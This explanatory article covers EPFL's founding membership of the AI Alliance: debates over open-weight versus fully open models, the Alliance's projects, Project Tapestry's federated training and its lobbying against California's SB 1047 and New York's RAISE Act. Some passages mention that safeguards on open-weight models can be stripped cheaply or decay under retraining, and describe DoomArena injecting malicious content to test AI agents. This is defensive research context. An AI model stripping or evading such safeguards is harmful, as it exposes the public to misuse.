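# EPFL as a founding member of the AI Alliance

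## What EPFL joined in December 2023, and why it said it did

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, non-profits and public agencies that promotes open artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023. (The European AI Alliance, a forum run by the European Commission, is unrelated.) The first membership list included both of Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, EPFL (École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne) and ETH Zurich. The two schools run much of their AI work jointly, so it is easy to attribute one school's statements or actions to the other by mistake.

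### What "open" can mean

Openness in AI is a matter of degree, and much of the argument about the Alliance depends on which degree a speaker means. A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training examples well. The resulting numbers are the model weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer, and can train it further for purposes the developer never planned. A company that keeps the weights private can instead sell access to the model, and can cut off a customer it objects to.

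An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. The developer cannot recall copies that others have already made. But outsiders can learn little from the weights about how the developer produced them. *AI openness*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, breaks a model down into code, documentation and data. A developer can publish or withhold each of these separately, and the licence determines who may use what. With the weights alone, a researcher can test how a model behaves, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check which texts it learned from and whether they included private or copyrighted material.

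A fully open model is one whose developers release the weights, the training code and the training data (or the means to rebuild the data) under a permissive licence. EPFL later helped to build such a model, Apertus. The technical report on it, *Apertus* (2025), criticises open-weight releases for revealing little about their training data beyond its size. When the Alliance started, its organisers had not yet settled what they meant by "open", as Lazzaro reported in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (2023).

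### The launch

The AI Alliance's launch page lists 57 organisations, including IBM and Meta. Roughly sorted, they are 26 companies, 18 universities and 13 others, which include research institutes, public agencies, foundations, non-profits and one hospital group. The companies include chip makers such as AMD and Intel, established computing firms such as Dell and Oracle, and start-ups such as Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models. The public bodies include NASA and the US National Science Foundation. EPFL was one of three organisations with a Swiss address, alongside ETH Zurich and CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva.

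Lazzaro noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not joined, and attributed their absence to the closed approach all three had taken until then. TechTarget also listed Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as missing, and Clarke, in *IBM, Meta launch alliance for open, safe, responsible AI*, added the chip maker Nvidia. IBM did little to hide that it had these rivals in mind. Darío Gil, the head of its research laboratory, complained that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". When Weiss, in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023), asked him which ones, Gil answered, "You know who." The Alliance therefore had a competitive purpose for at least one of its two founders, though the universities may have had other aims.

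IBM and Meta set out six objectives for the Alliance's projects:

- to develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools;
- to advance open foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks), including multilingual and scientific ones;
- to widen the range of usable AI chips by improving the software that runs on them;
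- to support AI skills and exploratory research, with academics and students taking part;
- to produce educational material on AI's benefits, risks and "precision regulation" for the public and policymakers;
- to start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe, open development and show what members do with open technology.

Most of this is ordinary work for a technical university. The item on policymakers is different because it involves the coalition in political debate. EPFL put its name to the whole programme but did not commit to carrying out any particular part of it. Lazzaro reported that members would start and run projects independently, and that others could join if they chose.

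The Alliance also had little structure yet. Its founders planned working groups, a governing board and a technical oversight committee, but Gil told Weiss that they were still working out the governance, which might lead to a separate non-profit. EPFL therefore endorsed a set of aims before anyone had published rules on who would decide what the Alliance did or said.

The launch page does not make clear whether EPFL was a founding member or a collaborator. Its heading refers to "over 50 Founding Members and Collaborators" and names EPFL, while the full list appears under "Partners and collaborators". Neither IBM nor Meta marked who belonged in which group. In the statements they supplied, AMD, the Cleveland Clinic and Red Hat called themselves founding members, whereas the National Science Foundation wrote of partnering with the Alliance through a government research programme. EPFL's representatives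 used neither description. Calling EPFL a founding member is reasonable, since it was there from the first day and Clarke and other reporters treated everyone on the list as one. The label should not be taken to mean that EPFL helped to design the Alliance, for which there is no evidence.

### EPFL's two sentences

EPFL gave its reason for joining in two sentences from Marcel Salathé and Pascal Frossard, the co-directors of the EPFL AI Center, which coordinates AI work across the school. Salathé is a professor of digital epidemiology, and Frossard is a professor of electrical engineering. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures*, Frossard worked at an IBM research centre in New York State before he came to Lausanne in 2003. Nothing connects that job with EPFL's decision two decades later.

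EPFL's statement on the AI Alliance's launch page says that EPFL is "committed to the open, transparent, and safe development of AI" because AI matters to everyone. It gives the Alliance as an example of the "global collaborations" through which EPFL wants to make progress in AI "ethical, efficient, and universally beneficent".

Those terms are broad. A supporter of closed models could also favor ethics and universal benefit. Efficiency is less expected, and could refer to energy use, computing cost or the speed of research, but Salathé and Frossard do not explain it. Only openness ties the statement to this coalition, and they do not say how much openness they mean, so the statement fits an open-weight model as well as a fully open one. The word "like" makes the Alliance one example of a general policy of international collaboration, and they do not claim that EPFL needed this partnership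 in particular.

The statement contains no promise of money, staff or computing time, and no project. It contains no position on how governments should regulate AI or whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Salathé and Frossard also don't mention IBM or Meta.

Some of the launch-day quotations in the same collection were specific, though such quotations are usually bland. Varsha Apte of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay hoped to contribute speech and language models for a wider range of languages, accents and dialects. Orran Krieger offered Alliance researchers the Mass Open Cloud, a computing platform that Boston University and Harvard operate. Asher Cohen, president of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote that the members would together "advocate for policies" in favour of open AI. The University of Tokyo and Berkeley each supplied a single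 general sentence, and EPFL's contribution was closer to theirs.

EPFL does not appear to have published a longer explanation or a separate news item about joining. In November 2026, the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI*, a web page on its partners and collaborators, had no entry for the AI Alliance. It had entries for Google and Sony, and one describing EPFL as a founding member of the International Computation and AI Network, which works to broaden access to computing power and expertise. The omission suggests that the Center does not treat the Alliance as one of its main partnerships, but it does not prove that EPFL has left, since a partners page need not list every membership.

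### Three weeks in late 2023

*Opening of the new EPFL AI Center* (Rochat, 2023) announced the Center on 14 November, three weeks before its directors spoke for EPFL. EPFL described the Center as a hub for research, teaching and innovation, with a focus on "safe and effective AI" for all sectors of society, and Salathé spoke of collaboration with industry and the public sector. The announcement also linked the Center's work to the Bletchley Declaration, in which Switzerland and many other countries had just agreed to identify shared risks from AI and build a scientific understanding of them. EPFL was thus already talking about safety, wide benefit and collaboration before the Alliance launched, but not about open models.

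On Monday 4 December, the day before the Alliance's launch, EPFL and ETH Zurich announced the Swiss AI Initiative. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* confirms the date, as does The Swiss Times' same-day report, *Swiss initiative aims to make AI more transparent* (2023). The two schools planned to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on Alps, a new supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,000 graphics processors. The announcement, which the EPFL AI Center republished as *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), set aside ten million processor-hours for the first year, equal to about six weeks' use of the entire machine. More than 75 professors from across Switzerland had already signed up.

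EPFL was much more exact about openness here. Jan Hesthaven, its provost, said that everyone must be able to understand how the developers trained the models and what sort of data they used. Publishing the weights alone would not meet that standard. Hesthaven was talking about the Swiss models, not the Alliance, but his remark is the best available guide to what EPFL's leadership meant by "open" that week.

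ETH Zurich's part of the announcement fits less well with joining the Alliance. Christian Wolfrum, ETH's vice president for research, argued that science should take the lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations", and tied this to Switzerland's digital sovereignty. A day later, both schools appeared in a coalition led by two multinational corporations. The positions are compatible if one sees the Alliance as a check on companies with closed models, which is roughly how Gil presented it, but they are harder to reconcile if the worry is dependence on large companies in general. Neither school has publicly addressed this.

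Reading the three events as one plan relies on inference. The new Center gave EPFL two people who could speak for the whole school on AI, and the Swiss AI Initiative gave it a project that closely matched the Alliance's aim of building multilingual open models. But neither announcement mentions the Alliance, although the one for the Swiss AI Initiative mentions the schools' membership of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. IBM and Meta also set the timing of the Alliance's launch and had more than fifty other organisations to coordinate, so the one-day gap may be a coincidence.

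### What other universities said and signed

ETH Zurich supplied no statement of its own for the launch that could add to the Swiss reasons for joining. Martin Vechev, an ETH professor, is quoted, but as scientific director of INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria.

Imperial College London gave a reason about as general as EPFL's, with a different emphasis. Bob Shorten, who heads its school of design engineering, said that community engagement was essential to making AI trusted, responsible, transparent and auditable. "Auditable" is slightly firmer than anything in EPFL's statement, since it implies that outsiders can inspect a system and find fault with it. In its own article, *Imperial joins international AI Alliance*, Imperial called itself a founding member and said that the Alliance would advocate for open innovation with policy and regulatory bodies. EPFL's statement doesn't mention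 any such advocacy.

The Technical University of Munich (TUM) published a far more detailed account the day after the launch (TUM, 2023). In it, Sami Haddadin, the professor who brought the university into the Alliance, contrasted the Alliance with OpenAI, which TUM described as a former non-profit project that now developed proprietary systems for its own benefit. He wanted open models and joint research with industry, and TUM wrote of designing a "Linux for AI", after the free operating system that volunteers and companies maintain together. Haddadin said partners would engage in "a dynamic exchange of data and resources". TUM could contribute its robotics expertise and data from its own test sites, and IBM its experience with foundation models. The two expected to start a joint project within months.

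TUM also signed a letter of intent for the Alliance. A photograph with the article shows four of its professors with the signed letter and Alessandro Curioni, the director of IBM Research Zurich. Such letters normally record what the parties plan to do without binding them, and TUM did not publish the terms. Still, the photograph shows that joining could involve a written understanding with IBM itself, at a time when the Alliance had no settled governance. Curioni also appears in Imperial College London's article, so IBM's research arm in Europe may well have recruited the European universities one by one. If so, EPFL could have received a similar letter, but no source shows that it did, or that it agreed to exchange data or start a project with IBM.

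The AI Alliance now has two legal bodies: a research and education charity, the AI Alliance Community, and a trade body for companies, the AI Alliance Industry Association. The Community charges no fee, according to an AI Alliance help page, but asks each member to put time, talent or assets into at least one working group or project. The Association charges companies between $1,250 and $75,000 a year. The Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?* lists the areas in which members can take part, from safety and open models to "AI advocacy and policy". These terms date from after the launch and do not show what, if anything, EPFL promised in 2023.

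## The case for the Alliance: open models and shared safety tools

EPFL endorsed open AI in 2023 without arguing for it. Others in the Alliance gave several independent arguments, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Why supporters want open models

Meta has stressed that outsiders can inspect open models. At the launch Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that open development lets more people work on safety. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, gave the reasoning in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024): many people can scrutinise an open model, and such scrutiny has made open-source software more secure. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read billions of weights and correct a mistake in them as a programmer can with source code. Outsiders who want to explain a model's behaviour often need its training data as well as its weights. Two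 speakers made this point at a workshop in Paris in May 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Roberto Di Cosmo of Software Heritage, an archive of source code, said that undisclosed training data limits inspection. Hector Liu of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, wanted developers to be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. The argument from inspection supports fully open models, such as EPFL's Apertus, better than it supports Meta's open-weight Llama models.

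Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led Meta's AI research, became the Alliance's chief science adviser in April 2026. In the AI Alliance announcement, he credited open science and open-source software with some of the most important advances in technology. The owner of a closed model decides which experiments a university can run on it. Customers normally can't retrain all of its weights or compare the raw model with the version trained to follow instructions. In June 2026, a contributor to the Alliance's code, jneums (2026), in *[EXP-001] Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot (sovereign-alignment)*, did both with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and needed only one or two graphics cards for the retraining.

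LeCun's main concern, though, is control. "No single company or country should determine who can build on it," he said of AI in an AI Alliance statement in June 2026. But he doesn't think publishing weights is enough. He argues on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page that most of the world downloads the finished model and "almost no one shapes the process". The company that trains an open-weight model still chooses its data and aims, and can keep the next model private. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. If the aim is to spread control, institutions need to share in the training as well as the finished model.

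The Alliance's argument about safety tests is less developed. Its working groups address AI's problems "collaboratively and transparently", according to the AI Alliance projects page, and IBM and Meta listed shared benchmarks and safety tools among their objectives at the launch. Presumably the reasoning is that a developer that writes its own test can choose one its model will pass, while a test that many parties have agreed on is harder to manipulate. The leadership of the Alliance's charity lends this some support, since the Alliance lists the executive director of MLCommons, a consortium that runs widely used AI benchmarks, alongside people from IBM and smaller companies.

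### Weights that nobody can recall

Open access to a model helps researchers, but it also helps people who want to do harm. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse and repair faulty safeguards, but it cannot do either for copies that other people have downloaded. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes this objection, and adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that misuse is harder to prevent or trace outside monitored systems. The report also says that open-weight models have large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources.

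Safeguards can also weaken without an attack. A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and further training can undo some of that. jneums found that the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B did worse on a test of refusals and safety after more training on Arabic Wikipedia articles, and attributed this to decay of the model's earlier alignment training, not to the content of the articles.

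Zuckerberg's 2024 letter contains the fullest reply from a founder of the Alliance. He argued that a model's risk should be judged by how much it adds to what a person can quickly find with a search engine. He also expected large institutions with strong open models to hold off smaller attackers, and thought that hostile states would probably steal closed weights anyway. The claim about large institutions may hold for spam or some hacking, where defenders can use the same models at greater scale, but it is doubtful in general because computing power gives much less protection against a biological weapon.

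Researchers can test how much a model adds, as Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, they retrained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and in biology it went only slightly beyond the open models already available. This supports Zuckerberg's reply for one model in 2025. It is weaker support for a general policy, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

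Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models of about seven billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach them the material, but they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. Filtering looks like the best available answer to the objection, though it only suits dangers that depend on fairly specialised knowledge, because a general skill such as programming is too useful to leave out.

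### What the Alliance has built

Most of the Alliance's own output poses little risk of misuse because it consists of guides, testing software and data catalogues. The Alliance's July 2025 project list separates "managed" projects, which the Alliance owns, from "supported" projects, which members lead. Both must meet minimum rules on transparency, licensing and conduct. The Alliance owned five of the seven safety and evaluation projects on the list, but its members had built the two most substantial pieces of software.

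One shared tool is unitxt, a Python library developed mainly by IBM Research. It breaks an AI test into reusable parts, such as the dataset, the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule, so that two teams can run the test the same way. This matters because a small change in wording can alter a model's score.

The other is DoomArena, a tool from the software company ServiceNow for testing the security of AI agents, which are systems that act for a user on websites and in other software. DoomArena sits between the agent and a simulated environment and inserts malicious content while the agent works. The tester decides which parts of the environment an attacker can reach, picks an attack from a library and defines what counts as success. The tool works with existing agent benchmarks without changes to their code, so a tester can measure how often an attack works and how much a defence reduces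 the agent's usefulness.

The Alliance's own Evaluation Is for Everyone has the more modest aim of helping AI application developers find and run suitable safety tests, using a companion project that packages popular testing tools. Other Alliance-owned projects explain trust and safety to newcomers or examine which risks matter most in fields such as health care and law.

This work is useful, but it does little to support the claim that tests are more credible when many parties build them. A shared catalogue can consist entirely of tests that single companies designed. IBM leads unitxt, and the Alliance's chairman, Anthony Annunziata, works for IBM. Better evidence would be a test that members designed together, ran on IBM's and Meta's models, and published regardless of the scores. The project list includes no such test. It also has no figures for users or downloads, so it is hard to tell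 how widely these tools are used. The tools mostly serve businesses that want reliable applications, which is a different problem from the misuse of a powerful model whose weights are public.

The data projects fit the case for openness more closely. The Open Trusted Data Initiative, which the Alliance owns, aims to define what makes a dataset open and to catalogue the datasets that qualify. To qualify, a dataset needs a clear licence and a record of where its contents came from. Without such records, the developers of a fully open model cannot be sure that they may publish their training data. The SYNTH Initiative, which the Alliance also owns, aims to create a corpus that includes artificial examples for teaching reasoning in languages with little written material online. Docling, which converts PDFs and other documents into usable text, is on the same list, but the AI Alliance names IBM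 Research as its principal developer.

### How Project Tapestry is meant to work

The Alliance's most ambitious answer to the problem of control is Project Tapestry, which it launched in April 2026. The plan is for institutions in different countries to train one model together without handing over their data. About 30 researchers and partners, among them Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, discussed the design at the Paris workshop. The training cycle has five steps:

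1. The consortium chooses a shared base model. AI Alliance's technical website for the project envisages starting from an existing open-weight model and moving later to one that the consortium has trained itself.
2. Each participating site receives a copy and trains it further on its own data, using its own computers.
3. The site sends back an update, which records how much its training has changed each weight. The data stays where it is.
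4. Reviewers examine the updates, and the project merges those it accepts into the base model.
5. The project sends out the improved base model, and the cycle begins again.

The simplest way to merge updates is to average them. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.54 at one site and 0.48 at another. The changes are +0.04 and −0.02, their average is +0.01, and the new shared value is 0.51. The same calculation is repeated for every weight in the model. Each site may also keep its own version, adapt it to local languages, laws or industries, and own the result outright.

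Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, wants this arrangement to prevent what he calls capture, in which a partner changes its strategy and withdraws something others depend on. Dean Wampler of IBM proposed borrowing from open-source software, where maintainers review each contribution, keep a history of changes and can undo them. Both ideas appear in the AI Alliance workshop report. Review will be harder for weights than for code, because a maintainer can read a software patch but can judge a weight update only by testing the resulting model. By the time someone finds a fault, other sites may have trained on top of the update.

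Keeping data at each site does not guarantee privacy either, since an update can contain traces of the data used to produce it. The project has assigned a working group to study such leaks and possible protections. One of these protections, secure aggregation, lets the coordinator see only the total of the updates. That protects each site, but it would also stop reviewers from examining a single site's contribution, so the project will have to compromise between privacy and review.

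Tapestry also strengthens the misuse objection. Under the workshop's plan, much of the safety work happens in each partner's own version. The consortium can undo a bad update to the shared base, but it cannot recall a version that a partner owns.

### The first result

The Alliance completed what it calls Milestone Zero on 1 September 2026 and published a post about it nine days later. Four sites took part: BharatGen, an Indian programme that builds AI for the country's languages; Monash University in Australia; and sites in Sydney and Virginia. They ran two proofs of concept and exchanged only model weights. The design worked at a basic level. When one site lost its connection, the others carried on from the latest update they had.

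The experiment also exposed two difficulties. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. Models that train apart for longer drift further from each other, so frequent merging helps, but every merge means sending an update across the world. At two bytes per weight and without compression, an update is about 8 gigabytes for a four-billion-parameter model and about 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The second difficulty was that the Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. A strong site may thus learn little from a weak one, although learning from other members' data is the main reason to join. These results suggest that some scientific problems remain, although the Alliance said when it launched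 Tapestry that the science was ready and only coordination was left.

The AI Alliance summary gives no model sizes or benchmark scores, and doesn't specify what became a third worse. It does report a failure. Further training on texts about a particular culture changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

The June experiment by jneums tested the same idea and may have been an early stage of that work. It trained some copies of Qwen3-4B on Arabic Wikipedia articles about value-laden subjects such as religion, law and family, and others on articles about neutral subjects such as weather and sport. The models then answered questions based on the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, with Egypt and Sweden about 1.5 points apart on each. Across four samples of articles, the value-laden texts moved the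 raw model 0.051 points closer to Egypt than the neutral texts did, about three times the variation between samples. But the total movement towards Egypt was only 0.039, below the 0.05 that jneums had set in advance as the standard for success. Earlier apparent successes had turned out to be noise. Even a clear pass would have been a very small shift, and training on Wikipedia articles about religion is a crude substitute for giving a model a culture.

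All this is a long way from a frontier model. Tapestry's stated goal is a system that performs better than any other, but its plan for the end of 2026 is a small model trained from scratch. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on public computers in Europe, some 250 times the size of the one in the June experiment. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so the difference in computing is smaller. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on another joint effort, the federated training of a language model across three US nuclear security laboratories. Those laboratories belong to one government agency, whereas Tapestry's partners have no common employer or legal system, which makes the Alliance's task harder. The roadmap puts a frontier-scale attempt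 in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and only if the project can find the computing power, data and money.

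## The case against the Alliance: industry advocacy under an open banner

EPFL and other universities and public bodies lend the Alliance their names, and critics ask what the companies in charge use those names for. They complain that the Alliance never settled what "open" means, that its founders profit from the openness it promotes, and that it campaigns against AI safety laws. The last complaint has the most evidence.

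### A word without a definition

At the launch, Lazzaro asked how the Alliance defined "open". Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president of AI research, did not want to claim that the Alliance had a view yet. He said a working group could sort out levels of openness and decide what should be open in every case.

Starting without a definition is defensible, since computer scientists also disagree about what "open" means. But a coalition without a definition can't tell a member that its models fall short, and critics already thought that Meta's did. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, although it withheld the training data and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Open-source licences normally let anyone use the software for any purpose. Lazzaro quoted a paper from the summer of 2023 that called Meta's claim "contested, shallow, and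 borderline dishonest", and he suspected that Meta now hoped to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them. A scale of openness need not favour Meta, though, since a fair one would put Llama 2 well below EPFL's Apertus.

The Alliance still had no definition of open source AI in 2025, when it commented on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* describes discussion of the term as "ongoing". The feedback cites a published framework for grading openness without adopting it, and bases its case on the performance of models with open weights, the loosest standard. In mid-2026 the page for prospective members of the Alliance's trade body, the AI Alliance Association, used "open source AI" throughout without defining it, so the Alliance probably still has no agreed meaning for the term.

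The same page listed Meta as a member, but nothing on it requires members to publish the weights of their own models, so Meta's membership is not evidence that it still releases open weights in late 2026. Zuckerberg had already warned in 2025 that the company would be selective about doing so.

### Who profits from open models

Meta and IBM have a commercial motive to promote open models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it little and undercuts rivals that sell access to theirs. IBM sells software and services that customers can use with models from many developers.

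Wai Chee Dimock, who taught for many years at Yale, another founding member, wrote the fullest early critique of the founders. In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, she argued that companies calling for open AI should be open about their own conduct. Content moderators in Kenya had sued Meta over pay and working conditions, and IBM had frozen hiring for thousands of office jobs it expected AI to take over. A day after the Alliance's launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos, and Dimock worried that "openness" could become a cover for exploiting users' privacy and property. She also pointed out that the European Union was considering an exemption for some open-source models in its AI Act, which would give companies a legal reason to call their models open source.

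Only the point about the exemption concerns what the founders could gain from the Alliance. The others are reasons to distrust Meta and IBM in general. Dimock also called the Alliance's goals critically important, thought that Llama might be less unsafe than OpenAI's closed models, and wanted the Alliance to start a public conversation about how much openness AI needs.

Two critics in the launch-day news coverage worried more about danger than about profit. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) quoted David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, which is also a founding member. He thought open source was good for most technology but warned that AI could fall into the wrong hands. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, called it irresponsible to release open AI models while no guardrails existed. If they are right,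 the commercial complaint becomes more serious, because the companies benefit from a release while the public bears much of the risk.

The founders replied that their rivals were shaping regulation to their own advantage. LeCun accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", and IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, described their warnings about open models as regulatory capture. Those three companies and Microsoft had formed their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. O'Brien does not report that the Forum lobbied, but there is plenty of other evidence that closed-model companies do. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $15 million for and against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's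 chief scientist, acknowledged in 2023 that there were commercial incentives against open source.

However, if strict safety laws were a scheme to crush open competitors, as the founders' account holds, the closed companies should have welcomed them. Yet large companies from both camps were on the same side over California's SB 1047, the best-known bill of this kind. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI resisted it. Google, Microsoft and Meta sent lawmakers long letters about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

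The Alliance's membership is a better defence. Lazzaro thought that bodies such as CERN and the National Science Foundation gave the group some balance against Meta. They can balance Meta only if they have a say in what the Alliance does, and its campaigns against safety laws are the best test of whether they do.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to very large models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million, or if someone spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of a covered model. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for dangerous abilities. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer could not release a model that carried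 an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The Alliance first objected to the bill in May 2024, and later published a statement in favour of a veto while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign. It argued that the bill would unduly burden open-source development, which would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones.

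Other opponents made stronger claims, some of which were wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) discusses the claim that the shutdown rule would end open models because developers cannot switch off copies others have downloaded. Earlier drafts of the bill were ambiguous on this, but the final text limits the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer", which excludes downloaded copies. Brookings also rejects the common claim that the bill directly regulated start-ups and academics, since hardly any could reach the cost threshold. By a rough calculation, EPFL was far below it. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the Swiss AI Initiative's whole first-year allocation of ten million hours would have cost about $30 million.

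Brookings does not name the Alliance, whose statement avoided both mistakes. The Alliance complained that start-ups would lose access to models that others release, and the bill's text gives this some support. The duty to take reasonable care was not limited to copies under the developer's control, and the safety protocol had to cover the risk that somebody would modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. Brookings reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it unreasonable to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Mozilla (2024), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also warned of harm to open source, so the concern was not just a cover for Meta's interests.

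So the objection was partly right, but it applied to a handful of very expensive models, and mainly to those that could help someone cause a disaster, which the bill was meant to discourage developers from releasing. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, had also changed it to help open developers. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports his explanation that they would not be responsible once somebody had turned their model into an effectively different one. The Alliance mentioned none of these changes and repeated that its concerns from May remained.

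Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mostly for other reasons. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned harm to innovation, but not open source. Nothing in the message suggests the Alliance changed his mind.

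The veto statement says "We, members of the AI Alliance" but doesn't name any, and no public record shows that the Alliance consulted its members first. The phrase probably did not mean that every member had agreed, since federal members such as NASA would be unlikely to advise a state governor on a bill. But the Alliance had not yet separated its lobbying from its research, and a reader could reasonably have thought that "we" included EPFL.

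### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate text covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, as well as models that cost more than $5 million to distil from one of these, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Large developers had to publish and follow a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains the strictest rule, which barred these developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

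In a letter to the legislature's leaders on 10 June, the AI Alliance Association called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York, arguing that developers would be liable for uses they could neither foresee nor prevent (AI Alliance, 2025). It dismissed the transparency rules as busywork. It also called the amount of computing an arbitrary measure of risk, since small models were catching up with large ones.

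"De facto ban" is an exaggeration. A developer with good evidence that a model's risk was reasonable could still have published the weights, and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the act, describes it as "centrally a transparency bill". The Association's objection that the standard was unclear is stronger, because a cautious legal department might well hold back a release that a court would have allowed.

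The Alliance's objection that a computing threshold misses small, dangerous models is harder to reconcile with the rest of its letter, because a law that also covered those models would burden many more open developers. The objection is reasonable, and Newsom had made it about SB 1047, although the RAISE Act's rule on distilled models partly dealt with it. The Alliance's alternative is to regulate uses. In its feedback to California, it argued that summarising a restaurant menu and summarising a patient's symptoms carry different risks, and that whoever deploys the model is often best placed to manage them. That approach works for a hospital but does little about a person who downloads a model to build a weapon, which is the kind of harm both bills addressed.

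The Alliance says it supports thoughtful regulation. Yet in its veto statement, its RAISE letter and its feedback to California, it proposed no binding duty for the developers of the most powerful models. In the feedback, it also questioned whether California needed any new AI laws.

By November 2025 the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and the Alliance was advertising against it. Field (2025) found in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the Alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", mentioned open AI only in passing and focused on 400,000 technology jobs and on investment. This is the best evidence that the Alliance acts as a general industry lobby, because any technology company could have run the same advertisements.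 Field asked nine American universities and university schools whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented.

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely follows SB 53, the milder law that California passed after the veto of SB 1047. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, which had been the Alliance's main objection. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the extra duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Companies need not report most incidents until someone has been harmed. For example, according to the San Francisco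 Public Press, a company need not report stolen model weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

The Alliance got much of what it wanted but was a small part of the campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, had more than $100 million to spend across the country. Andrew Gounardes, the Act's sponsor in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that the pressure came from venture capitalists and industry groups. Meta separately put $65 million into two political funds, far more than the Alliance spent on its advertisements.

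The argument reopened in late October 2026, when Gounardes and a colleague introduced a second bill. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), state-licensed examiners would check developers' safety work, and officials could limit the computing power developers use for training.

### Two bodies under one name

On 20 June 2025, ten days after the letter to New York, the Alliance announced its split into a charity, the Community, and a trade body, the Association. US tax law explains much of the design, because a charity may do only limited lobbying, while a trade association may make it a main activity.

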